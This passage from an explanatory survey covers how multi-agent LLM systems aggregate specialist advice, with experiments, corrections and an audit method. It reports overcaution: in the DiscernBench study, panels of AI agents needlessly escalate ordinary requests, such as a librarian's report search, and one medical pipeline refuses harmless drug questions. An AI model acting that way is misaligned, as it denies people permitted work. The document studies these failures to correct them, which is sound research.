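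The successful pairings differed from the others in that the critic was better than the judge at telling whether a solution was correct, and the judge checked what the critic said instead of merely summarizing it. A critic can apparently lead a judge to check less. With gpt-oss-20B, one of the unsuccessful judges, signs of independent checking appeared in 67 to 82 percent of reviewed correct verdicts under consultancy, but only 16 to 31 percent when there was a critic. These two conditions are a plausible explanation for the successes, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

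The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap either. Elasky and colleagues explain that a second consultant adds advocacy but no independent check. The same is usually true of a second specialist.

### From debaters to specialists

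Debaters contest the same claim, whereas specialists usually make different ones. When the security agent reports that the login page permits unlimited password attempts, the performance agent reports that search is slow, rather than arguing that the flaw is harmless. The orchestrator reads each claim without a rebuttal, so it is closer to a judge in several consultancies at once than to a debate judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and notes that many errors in earlier human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence.

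Specialists can favor opposite decisions without challenging each other's claims as debaters would. When the usability agent recommends shipping the app and the security agent recommends holding it, the usability agent can argue entirely from the benefits of the new checkout, without checking whether the login flaw is real. The economic case for advocates assumes that opposing sides will search for facts that weaken each other's arguments, but an ordinary specialist prompt doesn't include this instruction.

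The arithmetic used to detect overconfidence in debaters also doesn't apply to specialists' findings. A security agent can be 90 percent sure it found a flaw and a performance agent 90 percent sure it found a slowdown, and both can be right. The arithmetic does apply to importance weights, because they are shares of one decision. Overconfidence about winning is therefore more like claiming too large a share of the decision than like misjudging a finding. Still, specialists don't normally think of their reports as winning or losing, and no debate experiment has measured how much of a decision an advocate claims for its side.

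The comparison with consultancy is also imperfect. A security agent can report that the login page is safe, so it is an open consultant about the facts. But if its prompt tells it to represent security, it may argue that security is important whatever the facts are, much like a consultant with an assigned side. A low error rate on its findings wouldn't show that its importance weights are reliable.

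A developer could bring the system closer to a debate by adding a critic for each report. The results of Elasky and colleagues suggest that one critique of a finding might be enough, provided the critic knows more about security than the aggregator does and the aggregator checks the critique. For instance, the critic might point out that another part of the system already blocks repeated password attempts.

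It is much less clear that a critic would help with the claim that security deserves 60 percent of the decision. Code can be tested, and claims about COVID-19 can be checked against scientific articles, but importance weights seldom have a known correct answer. Among these experiments, the moral dilemmas are the most similar to a dispute about importance, and the judge in those usually chose the same position no matter who argued for it. The aggregator's own priorities might likewise matter more in such a dispute than anything the specialists say.

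## Experiments on how aggregators treat specialist advice

A single overcautious specialist can decide the final recommendation even when the other specialists disagree. Sheshanarayana and Magar (2026) studied this in *DiscernBench*, using 600 situations from public sources such as aviation accident reports. In each situation, a supervisor or colleague makes a request, and an agent must cooperate, refuse or escalate the request to a higher authority. Each answer is correct in about a third of the situations.

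### One alarm against two other opinions

The researchers tested eight models in three arrangements. In the first, one agent decided alone. In the second, a specialist checked the request for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, then advised a final agent. In the third, three specialists split these checks and could revise their reports if they disagreed. A final agent then decided.

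| Arrangement | Accuracy | Needless escalation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 59.1% | 3.8% |
| One specialist and a final agent | 59.9% | 15.8% |
| Three specialists and a final agent | 55.5% | 28.3% |

The last column covers only cases where escalating was wrong. The three smallest models rarely escalated, except that one did so 11 percent of the time in the second arrangement. The other five escalated on average about 6 percent of the time with one agent and 43 percent with the panel. For comparison, the majority answer of three human annotators was 96 percent accurate and was almost never a needless escalation.

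In one case, a homeland security analyst asks a librarian for government reports on transportation security. The policy and hidden-harm specialists recommended cooperating, since finding reports is a librarian's job. The oversight specialist recommended escalating because the subject was security. It kept its recommendation after reading the other specialists' reports, and the final agent escalated.

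The final agents caused much of the problem. A simple majority vote over the specialists' first recommendations escalated needlessly in about 15 percent of cases on average, excluding cases with no majority. The comparison is clearest for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, whose final agent escalated needlessly 43 percent of the time when it saw only the first reports, compared with 22 percent for the vote. The final agent had been instructed not to escalate merely because specialists disagreed.

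How much influence a lone specialist had depended on the model and on the recommendation. This table shows how often the final agent followed a recommendation that only one specialist had made:

| Model | Escalate | Cooperate | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 70% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 57% | 2% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 1% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11% | 5% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 81% | 5% |

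Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable. If only one specialist recommends cooperating, the other two have each found a reason not to. Some lone recommendations also come from three-way splits, where there is no majority to override. But the models differ so much that the same alarm from a security agent could block a release under one aggregator and have no effect under another.

Ignoring every lone recommendation to escalate would also be a mistake. Mistral's final agent followed 571 of 818 such recommendations, and although about 414 of those escalations were wrong, about 157 were right.

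Sheshanarayana and Magar warn that these patterns reflect their panel's design. They deliberately gave each specialist a different reason to object to a request, and no agent represented the harm of delay. Removing the oversight specialist cut Phi-4's rate of needless escalation from 42 to 23 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 24 to 21 percent. The study doesn't measure advocacy bias directly, because it didn't compare each specialist's recommendations with those of the same model in another role.

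### What makes wrong advice persuasive

A specialist can gain influence through the way it argues, without stating a higher severity or confidence. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a representative agent the opinions of five peers and asked it for a final answer. The questions all had known answers and covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools. The researchers secretly told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer.

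Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five were misleading. A single peer could do more damage with a longer argument. When the peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on stereotype questions that contained enough information to answer, but changed little on questions that didn't. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on both kinds.

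More capable peers were also more misleading. Replacing three Qwen2.5 7B peers with the 14B version lowered the representative agent's accuracy. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but no peer was labeled an expert, so the agent could judge expertise only from the arguments. The result therefore shows that better models write more convincing wrong arguments. Telling the misleading peers to stress their experience or use formal logic lowered accuracy further on the academic questions when the representative agent was the 14B model, but not when it was the 7B model.

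Longer arguments also contain more claims, so the experiment can't show that length alone persuades. The peers were also trying to mislead, whereas an exaggerating specialist often starts from a true finding. The results are still a concern for role-prompted specialists, because expert roles can make answers deeper and more technical without making them more accurate.

Agents can also give too much weight to a specialist that makes no argument. In the astronomy test in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, the general model scored 96.7 percent by itself and the specialist AstroSage scored 67.1 percent. Agents with access to AstroSage scored 68.5 percent, so consulting it led them to miss about 43 more of the 152 questions. Agents showed the same deference on medical exam questions, where they used the weaker specialist BioMistral in every run and adopted its answers.

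Giving agents a tool to check their score against the correct answers didn't raise performance much on the astronomy test. The agents may have assumed that a specialized model must be better, or they may never have tried answering the questions themselves. The setup may also have encouraged them to use specialist models, since it supplied these models along with links to their papers and code.

### Teams that dilute their expert

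Teams of models can also give their best member too little weight. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested this with exercises that psychologists use to study human teams. In one, four agents rank 15 items by their importance for surviving a crash landing on the moon. The team's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position in its ranking and in NASA's.

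The researchers gave one agent on the team the reasoning behind the official ranking. The team discussed the problem for four rounds, and then a randomly chosen member submitted its answer. Teams were made up of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, GPT-4o-mini agents, or two of each. A second exercise was about survival at sea, and in a third, the team had to choose a student president using information that only one agent had in full.

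| Exercise | Extra error, expert not named | Extra error, expert named |
|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 79% | 82% |
| Survival at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student president | 99% | 74% |

These percentages show how much larger the team's error was than the expert's. They may look dramatic partly because an agent with the official reasoning should make few errors. Naming the expert made almost no difference in the survival exercises, even with prompts designed to encourage deference, which is more telling than the percentages. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

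Judging by the transcripts, compromise may explain this. In one moon discussion, the expert opposed moving a heating unit higher in the ranking because the spacesuits already controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed eighth place as a compromise. Across the moon discussions, teams did worse relative to their expert when non-experts proposed more compromises (a correlation of 0.55) and when the expert conceded more (0.58). They did better when non-experts deferred. The student president exercise showed the same pattern, but the results for survival at sea weren't statistically significant. These are correlations, so harder disagreements may have caused both the compromises and the errors.

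The researchers also tested teams on difficult benchmark questions, using stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In these tests, the expert could change with each question.

| Benchmark | Team | Team told who the expert was | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 50.0% | 54.0% | 61.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.0% | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 35.0% | 46.5% |
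| MATH-500 | 67.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 85.0% | 89.0% | 92.5% |

Compared with the last column, losses on these benchmarks were 8 to 38 percent for teams that had not been told who the expert was and 4 to 25 percent for teams that had. The paper incorrectly says the 8 to 38 percent losses occurred even when teams knew who the expert was. Naming the expert closed between a third and just over half of the gap, so failing to recognize the expert was a large part of the problem on these questions.

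The last column is also a very demanding standard because it counts lucky guesses as expertise. If four agents guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68 percent of the time, but no real aggregator could know which guess to trust.

In the three exercises, teams fell further behind their expert as they grew from two to eight agents. The willingness to compromise may have helped against sabotage, since performance barely fell when the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. Discounting an extreme report protects a team if the report is wrong, but the team often can't tell whether it is, and discounting a correct report hurts its performance.

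This seems to conflict with *DiscernBench*, where one specialist could often determine the result. The available answers may explain the difference. A team can place an item halfway between two proposed ranks, but an agent can't half-cooperate with a request. Escalating may even look like the compromise between cooperating and refusing. If so, the same tendency to compromise could reduce an expert's influence in the ranking task and increase an alarmist's influence in *DiscernBench*.

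### Influence through confidence

When agents compromise, the ones that give the least ground have the most influence. A simple model shows how much. Suppose agent $i$ starts at position $x_i$, and in each round moves a fraction $s_i$ of the way toward the group's current average. The moves toward the average, before multiplying by these fractions, always sum to zero. The total of $x_i/s_i$ therefore never changes, and the group ends up at

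$$c=\frac{\sum_i x_i/s_i}{\sum_i 1/s_i}.$$

An agent's influence is proportional to $1/s_i$, so an agent that moves half as far in each round has twice the influence.

In the earlier release example, the correct weight for security was 0.50. The security agent reported 0.62 and the other two reported 0.44. If all three move at the same rate, they settle on 0.50 and their biases cancel. If the security agent moves only 10 percent of the way in each round while the others move 40 percent, it has two thirds of the influence and the group settles on 0.56, even though its opening claim is the same.

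The same firmness would help if the security agent were right. In the student president exercise, teams came closer to their expert's performance when the expert held its position (a correlation of −0.57 between holding position and the team's shortfall from the expert). But confidence is a poor guide to which agent should have this influence. Debating models often become more confident whichever side they argue, although the agents in the clinic study often lost their role differences during deliberation instead of holding their positions.

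A group can also turn a slight shared preference into near-unanimity. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with an equation from physics. Suppose each agent chooses between holding a release (+1) and shipping it (−1), and $m(t)$ is the average choice in round $t$. In a large group of identical agents, the next average is

$$m(t+1)=\tanh[\beta(Jm(t)+h)].$$

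Here $h$ is each agent's own preference, $J$ is the influence of the other agents' choices, and $\beta$ is how consistently an agent picks the option it currently favors. The function tanh keeps the average between −1 and 1.

With $\beta=1$ and a slight preference for holding ($h=0.05$), agents that ignored one another would choose to hold 52.5 percent of the time. Weak social influence ($J=0.5$) raises that share to about 55 percent, and strong influence ($J=1.5$) raises it to about 94 percent. The behavior changes when $\beta J$ passes 1, though more gradually in small groups.

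Okawa tested this by having ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents build stock portfolios at different sampling temperatures, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American stocks became a consensus within one or two rounds, and returns suffered. At higher temperatures, the groups were less likely to settle on their initial preference. Mixing different agents also weakened the effect, which suggests it would be weaker among specialists built from different models than among copies of one model.

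### The chair's own leaning

The agent that makes the final decision can influence it more than any specialist does. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spine surgery department with seven agents. The agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, compression of the spinal cord caused by wear in the neck. The researchers generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them in every run. They changed only the instructions for the chair, which made the decision, and for its deputy.

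| Chair | Operate now | Tests first | Surgery planned, now or later | All three runs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57% | 42% | 100% | 50% |
| Consultative | 52% | 48% | 100% | 40% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 7% | 100% | 85% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 95% | 88% | 90% |

The chair's persona mostly affected when the chair chose to operate rather than whether it did. Some of this was predictable because the instructions told the autocratic chair to rule quickly and reject certain objections. But when the instructions described only the chair's personality, without mentioning treatment or tests, the autocratic chair still chose to operate now in 77.5 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent for the avoidant chair. On ten of the cases, the main effects were also in the same direction when a different model played the chair and deputy.

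The last column shows why consistency is a poor test of an aggregator. If an autocratic chair chose to operate now with a probability of 0.933 regardless of the patient, three runs would agree

$$0.933^3+0.067^3\approx 81\%$$

of the time. The actual figure was 85 percent, so nearly all of the agreement could come from giving almost everyone the same answer. A developer who chose the most repeatable chair would have picked one of the two that leaned hardest in one direction.

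The chair's persona also affected whether it addressed specialists' warnings. The autocratic chair left 22 percentage points more of the neurologist's warnings unaddressed than the neutral chair did. It did better with the most important warnings, which the program gave the chair as a list to answer. It acted on 76 percent of those, compared with 96 percent for the neutral chair, but this difference could be due to chance because only nine cases had such warnings.

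Bai and colleagues had no correct answer to compare with, so these results show differences between chairs, not error rates. A tester could also reverse their method by keeping the chair fixed and replaying the same reports, changing only the severity that one specialist states. The change in the final decision would show the effect of the exaggeration. The experiment by Ko and colleagues is similar, but its misleading peers argued for wrong answers instead of exaggerating the importance of true findings.

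### Bias along a chain of agents

Some systems have no chair and pass each agent's reasoning to the next. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, found that a slight preference tends to grow along such a chain, even when the agents have different professions. In each of 70 scenarios, such as visa applications and organ transplants, the agents divided 100 percent of their support among three people who differed in age, gender and race.

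The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly support was divided among the options. For three options, the version in their worked example equals two thirds of the difference between the largest and smallest shares. Shares of 60, 20 and 20 percent give 0.27, while shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent give 0.40.

In chains of identical agents, unevenness grew from the first agent to the fourth. It also grew when the agents acted as a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer and a merchant. An agent told to reflect critically on the others' work sometimes reduced the unevenness, but only temporarily. In more densely connected systems of four successive units, the final unevenness was 2.04 times the starting level with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two.

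This bias differs from advocacy for a domain. The agents were choosing between people, and the study didn't measure whether the doctor favored medical considerations. Greater unevenness can also be justified, since a group should become more decisive if it finds a good reason to prefer one option. At least one prompt told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so the results may overstate the bias that would appear without that instruction.

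One test shows how an early report can influence the agents that follow. The researchers added a sentence to a visa scenario: "Innovative achievements are often accomplished by young people in society." They call it neutral, although it favors the young. The first agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, cited the sentence and strongly favored the youngest applicant, and the later agents treated its reasoning as confirmation. Without the sentence, support had stayed balanced. If a security agent reports first in a similar chain, later agents could amplify its emphasis on security even if they have no reason of their own to favor it.

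## Corrections tried in working systems

Most corrections that developers have tried change how the aggregator treats the specialists' reports and leave the specialists themselves unchanged. Tests of these corrections usually measure whether final answers improved. This is only indirect evidence about advocacy bias, because a system can become more accurate while its specialists still claim too much.

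### Severity caps and fixed weights

The simplest correction is to decide in advance how much each domain can count. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, did this for CodeX-Verify, a system whose four agents check code for problems with correctness, security, performance and style. These agents are programs that search for known patterns, so no role prompt can bias them. But a finding graded too high distorts the verdict just as it would if a language model had written it.

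A code sample fails if it has any critical finding, one high-severity security finding or two high-severity correctness findings. Style findings always get the lowest severity rating, so they can't block a change. Unlike payments for accuracy, a cap like this works even on agents that don't respond to incentives.

With the initial rules, the system wrongly flagged 80 percent of good code. After tuning, it flagged 50 percent (14 of 28 good samples) and still caught 76 percent of the bugs. Most of the improvement came from downgrading style findings from medium to low, although Rajan gives the size of that effect as 30 points in one passage and 40 in another. Relaxing the security rule as well cut false alarms to 20 percent, but the system then caught only 42 percent of the bugs. Capping a domain makes the system miss more bugs when that domain's findings often reveal real faults.

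The agents' scores also carry fixed weights: 0.45 for security, 0.35 for correctness, 0.15 for performance and 0.05 for style. Rajan chose them with a rule of thumb,

$$w_i \propto p_i\,(1-\bar\rho_i)\,\gamma_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the agent's accuracy when working alone, $\bar\rho_i$ is its average correlation with the other agents, and $\gamma_i$ is how critical its domain is. The security agent was only 20.7 percent accurate alone, compared with 75.9 percent for the correctness agent. It got the largest weight because Rajan set its $\gamma$ to 3, on the grounds that security bugs block deployment. Fixed weights stop an agent from claiming too much for its domain, but the designer may make the same mistake on its behalf.

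These weights raised the system's F1 score to 0.78, from 0.65 with equal weights. But a program that flagged every sample would have scored 0.84, because 71 of the 99 samples had bugs.

Rajan also tried every combination of agents on 29 of the samples. The correctness agent alone was right on 75.9 percent, and all four agents together were right on 72.4 percent. Adding only the security agent to the correctness agent lowered accuracy to 69.0 percent, entirely because the pair missed two more bugs. The security agent's high scores may have diluted the correctness agent's low ones. If the correctness agent scores a sample 0.2 out of 1 and the security agent finds nothing and scores it 1.0, their respective weights of 0.35 and 0.45 give an average of 0.65, which looks fairly healthy.

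When Rajan later re-evaluated the approach by running the code, the four-agent verifier did no better than chance, and four role-prompted specialists did not beat a single judge. No choice of weights could have fixed this, because weighting the reports cannot add information they lack.

Even when the specialists are good, a cap limits every finding in a domain, however serious. If the app company capped usability findings at "suggestion", the usability agent could not stop a release in which the checkout button does nothing on some phones.

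### Letting specialists abstain

Some systems let a specialist decline to judge matters outside its field. Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, built one for hospital diagnoses. A coordinating agent, the attending physician, first accepts or rejects each candidate diagnosis itself. It then picks three specialists to suit the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse every diagnosis, or stays neutral, and quotes evidence from the patient's notes. What happens next depends on the pattern of votes:

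| Keep | Refuse | Neutral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Accept the diagnosis |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | Reject it |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Use the attending physician's first judgment |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | The attending physician reads the arguments and decides |

The third row is a problem when only one specialist understands a diagnosis and the other two properly abstain. The expert's vote has no effect, because the system goes back to a judgment the attending physician made before hearing from anyone. In the app example, the security agent's finding about password attempts would be ignored if the performance and usability agents admitted they couldn't assess it. A better rule might send any lone vote to the attending physician with its evidence.

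Lu and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 cases from a Boston hospital, each with 6 to 12 candidate diagnoses. With Llama 3.1 70B, the system scored 87.5 on F1, compared with 78.7 for one agent and 85.8 for a majority vote among agents with identical prompts. It identified the exact set of correct diagnoses in 67.1 percent of cases, compared with 66.6 percent for the majority vote. With GPT-5.4, the system scored 91.3 and one agent scored 90.0. The system also differed from these alternatives in how it chose specialists and settled conflicts, so the results don't isolate the effect of abstention.

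Abstention also doesn't address advocacy bias. It keeps an addiction specialist agent from guessing about a narrowed artery, but agents overstate their domain when their specialty seems relevant, and then they have no reason to abstain. In one case, a 65-year-old man became unsteady after drinking vodka during the night, and a scan failed to show one of the arteries to his brain. The vascular surgeon agent attributed the unsteadiness to the artery and voted against alcohol as the cause, with a confidence of 0.6. The addiction specialist agent attributed it to alcohol, with a confidence of 0.9, and the neurologist agent agreed at 0.7.

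The attending physician agent chose alcohol as the cause, which matched the hospital's diagnosis. It cited both the timing of the drinks and the surgeon agent's lower confidence, so a more confident surgeon agent might have persuaded it with the same evidence. The attending physician also tells each specialist which evidence to prioritize, which could encourage selective reporting before the vote.

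### Learning whom to trust

A developer can use past answers to estimate how far to trust each specialist on each kind of question, instead of giving each one a fixed weight. Tenali, Sidheekh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliable Fusion of Conflicting Experts* with one small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in the roles of medical, physics and computer science experts. In each role, the model gave probabilities for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions.

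The method trains a probabilistic circuit, a type of model that can calculate exactly how its conclusion would change if one input were missing. From questions with known answers, the circuit learns how the three experts' reports relate to the correct answer on different kinds of questions. The credibility of expert $k$ is then

$$c_k = D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid \mathbf{p},z)\,\|\,P(Y\mid \mathbf{p}\setminus p_k,z)\big).$$

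Here $Y$ is the answer, $\mathbf{p}$ is the set of reports, $z$ is a numerical summary of the question, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Each expert's weight in the average of the reports is its credibility divided by the total credibility.

For the app release, suppose a trained circuit puts the probability that holding is the better choice at 0.70 with all three reports. It then recalculates without each one:

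| Missing report | Probability that holding is better | Credibility | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.40 | 0.184 | 0.84 |
| Performance | 0.65 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| Usability | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.13 |

If the agents' own probabilities for holding are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the weighted average is 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a plain average.

In this calculation, "credibility" is how much a report moves the conclusion. The security agent gets 84 percent of the weight because the circuit's answer depends on its report, which is desirable only if the circuit has correctly learned when security reports are reliable. The only protection against exaggeration comes from the training examples, and almost none exist with a known correct importance weight.

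The adjustable weights didn't improve accuracy in the test. They scored 66.5 percent, the same as weights learned once and then kept fixed. Always using the expert whose subject matched the question gave 67.2 percent. A variant that took the circuit's conclusion directly had the best calibration of the fusion methods, but its accuracy was 64.8 percent. Scores varied by several points between the three trials, so none of these differences is reliable. For a system that already knows which domain a question belongs to, Tenali and colleagues give little reason to prefer learned fusion to a simple router.

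### Testing a choice under pressure

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, avoid the need for training examples by checking how easily a model abandons its answer. They used three models at a time on 220 competition mathematics problems. Each model attempted a problem three times, and if every model's most common answer was the same, the system accepted it. Otherwise it went through the following steps:

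1. It kept one written solution for each distinct answer and rewrote them all in the same plain style. An answer could then no longer win because it appeared more often or because a judge preferred its formatting.
2. Each model chose among the rewritten solutions. If all three agreed, the process ended.
3. The system showed each model the solutions again, adding a second solution for the strongest rival to that model's choice. If no second solution was available, it reversed the order instead.
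4. An answer won if a majority chose it the second time and at least one of those models had also chosen it the first time. If no answer qualified, the system used the majority of the first choices, and failing that, the total votes from both rounds.

Suppose three models assess whether attackers could exploit the login flaw. Models A and B answer yes, and model C answers no. When the system gives each model an extra argument for the opposite answer, A and C keep their answers and B changes to no. "No" wins because it now has two of the three votes, including one from a model that kept its original answer.

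With the extra rival solution, models changed 59.8 percent of their wrong choices and 19.1 percent of their right ones, a difference of 40.7 points. Repeating the same question produced a difference of 32.5 points, so most of the difference comes from asking twice. When the first choices conflicted, accuracy was 37.6 percent without a second round, 39.2 percent with a repeated question and 41.6 percent with the extra rival. Rewriting the solutions in one style contributed about 2 points on problems where the models' original answers differed. Across all problems, the full method beat the best practical alternative by 3.2 to 6.2 points, depending on the combination of models, and used fewer tokens.

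Keeping one solution per answer would also help with specialists, because a company could no longer give ease of use more influence by adding a second usability agent. The pressure test is harder to transfer because it treats firmness as a sign of being right, which is reasonable only for models with no reason to favor an answer. A security agent prompted to represent security may hold its position whatever the evidence, and would then look especially reliable. The judges should therefore be models without specialist roles. The method also needs competing answers to one question, but specialists often report on different questions.

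### Reviewers with nothing to defend

A reviewer may be more willing to reject a finding if it has no findings of its own. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such reviewers in a system for research questions that require long searches. Agents post their findings on a shared board. Some search tasks let an agent post but not read, so that an early answer can't steer its search. This resembles having experts report at the same time, which protects against exaggeration in some economic models.

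Dedicated reviewers read the evidence on the board, without searching for more, and confirm a candidate answer, challenge it or propose an alternative. Before the orchestrator can answer, the system requires confirmation from at least one dedicated reviewer and at least one agent that has done other work. It also requires a task to look for a different answer. If the outstanding work takes too long (five minutes by default), these requirements become optional so that the system can finish.

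Using Qwen 3.5-27B, the full system answered 82.6 percent of 830 questions correctly. Letting every agent read the board lowered accuracy to 78.8 percent, and removing the checks on candidates lowered it to 76.6 percent. When the first candidate was wrong, teams kept it as their final answer in 22.3 percent of runs with restricted access to the board and 32.2 percent of runs in which every agent could read it.

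The 6 points lost by removing the checks can't all be credited to disinterested reviewers, because the checks also included agents testing their own findings and the search for alternatives. A run without the checks used only 23 percent as many tokens as a full run, and a majority vote over three such runs scored 79.9 percent while using fewer tokens than one full run. At comparable token use, the benefit of checking is probably closer to 3 points.

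The agents were also not completely separated. In 14.8 percent of the isolated search tasks, the orchestrator's instructions named a candidate that was already on the board. A specialist system could have the same leak if its orchestrator told the usability agent that the security agent had found a serious flaw.

A developer can also hide who wrote each report. Self-preference disappeared in experiments by Chae and colleagues when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. Lee and colleagues cite a method by Choi, Zhu and Li that applies anonymity to debate. Removing names may not be enough, because Lee and colleagues found that a solution's presentation could help identify the model that wrote it. Rewriting solutions in a common style made this harder.

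Hiding which agent wrote a report probably reduces advocacy bias less than it reduces favoritism toward an author. A report about unlimited password attempts is obviously about security, whoever wrote it, so an aggregator that overrates security will still do so. Hiding the author also removes information the aggregator might use to discount an agent that always exaggerates.

### Fewer specialists

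If specialists distort advice and add little knowledge, a developer can use fewer of them. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, began by assuming that a medical system should have one agent for each of 28 specialties. They settled on three specialist branches, for gastroenterology, ophthalmology and neurology, and a generalist for everything else. They chose the three by estimating how many points each specialty could add if its answers improved, and found diminishing returns when they tried cardiology or pediatrics.

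Even the three branches may not have helped. On 525 tasks from real clinicians' conversations, the full pipeline scored 0.677 out of 1, and an earlier single-agent version scored 0.674. The gap was larger with a different model as the grader (0.617 versus 0.578), but the researchers had also changed the searches and citations between versions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit specialty routing with 3.1 points, but they also report that every evaluation before the full-pipeline test ran only the first agent, so it isn't clear what the 3.1 points measure.

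Limiting when a check applies seems to have mattered more. The pipeline checks for dangerous combinations of drugs and conditions, such as certain painkillers for a patient with stomach bleeding. When the developers applied this check to every task, the system refused to answer harmless educational questions that mentioned a drug, and its score on a 50-task sample fell by 13.8 points. They then limited the check to outputs such as prescriptions and discharge instructions, and estimate that the restricted check added 2.2 points on the full set.

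The clinical panel that Lu and colleagues built also needed few specialists. On a 200-case subset, its F1 score rose from 64.8 with one specialist to 69.0 with three, then stayed between 67 and 68 with four to seven. But if a specialist is dropped, the remaining agents may all understate its domain. A generalist offers some protection if its instructions cover the domains that have no specialist.

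### Comparisons at equal cost

A panel of specialists usually produces more text than a single agent, and more attempts at a question can improve the answer even without specialization. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *AI Consilium* that tests of medical panels need controls that use the same amount of computation. They note that a multi-agent system often changes the number of attempts, the prompts, the available context and the method of combining answers all at once. In one study they cite, clinical agent systems used more than ten times as many tokens as a single model for only moderate gains in accuracy.

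Bokov and colleagues tested eight models on published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Agents in different clinical roles wrote opinions, which the system merged and revised into a final report. The final reports scored higher than the main role's first opinions on all five criteria that applied to both. The whole process therefore improved the text, but it also used more computation than the first opinions did, so this comparison alone can't show that the extra specialties were responsible.

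Several of the systems described above allow a fairer comparison. The scores below are accuracy, except for the clinical panel's, which are F1.

| System | Score | Alternative | Score of alternative | Tokens relative to system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcticSwarm | 82.6 | Vote over 20 runs of one agent | 62.5 | 1.0 |
| ArcticSwarm | 82.6 | Vote over 3 team runs without candidate checks | 79.9 | 0.7 |
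| Clinical panel (Llama) | 87.5 | Vote over 10 answers to one prompt | 78.9 | 1.2 |
| Clinical panel (Llama) | 87.5 | Vote among agents with identical prompts | 85.8 | 0.4 |
| Control and injection (Qwen, Phi, GLM) | 77.5 | Vote over all sampled answers | 71.8 | 1.1 |

Organization clearly helps in some of these systems, since plain voting with the same budget did much worse. It is less clear whether specialist roles help. The closest comparison comes from Lu and colleagues, who also tested MedAgents, an earlier system with fixed medical specialties. With Llama, MedAgents scored 82.8, compared with 85.8 for agents with identical prompts, and used three times as many tokens. With Gemma 3 27B, MedAgents scored higher, at 85.3 compared with 78.2. Agents in MedAgents could also revise their answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of roles.

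A cleaner test would run four versions of a system with the same model, tools and total number of tokens:

- one agent that can use the whole budget;
- several independent attempts by that agent, with a vote;
- several agents without roles, with the system's usual aggregator;
- the same agents with specialist roles.

The difference between the last two versions is the effect of the roles. If the version without roles does just as well, the developer can remove the specialist prompts, which are a likely source of advocacy bias.

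### How an overseer could audit a system

An overseer able to change the prompts and rerun old cases can check an existing system without knowing how its models work. The first step is to run each case several times without changing anything, because the recommendations will vary by chance. Small samples can mislead. In a 50-task trial, a new rule seemed to raise the score of Cruz and Rey-Blanco's pipeline by 3.4 points, but the score fell by 2.5 points on the full set of 525 tasks.

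The overseer then swaps the roles. In the app example, the model with the security agent's tools and findings would get the usability prompt, and vice versa. Each agent rates the same login flaw and checkout improvement before and after the swap, with the order of the two items varied. If agents rate the login flaw higher on the same evidence whenever they have the security role, the role is inflating the rating, or at least changing it for reasons not in the evidence.

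Next, the overseer removes one specialist at a time and records how often the recommendation changes. Suppose the system holds the release in 80 percent of runs when all three agents take part. The table compares the share of the decision each agent claims with its realized importance, meaning its share of the total change across these removals. The claimed shares are the earlier 60, 50 and 50 percent, scaled to add up to 100.

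| Agent removed | Runs that hold the release | Change in points | Realized importance | Claimed importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 30% | 50 | 77% | 38% |
| Performance | 75% | 5 | 8% | 31% |
| Usability | 90% | 10 | 15% | 31% |

Here the performance agent claims far more influence than it has, so correcting its claim would barely affect the outcome. The security agent has twice the influence it claims, so an overseer who read only the claims would underestimate its influence. Distinguishing a 5-point change from chance would take about 1,100 runs with the performance agent and as many without it. A few dozen runs would be enough to show the 50-point change.

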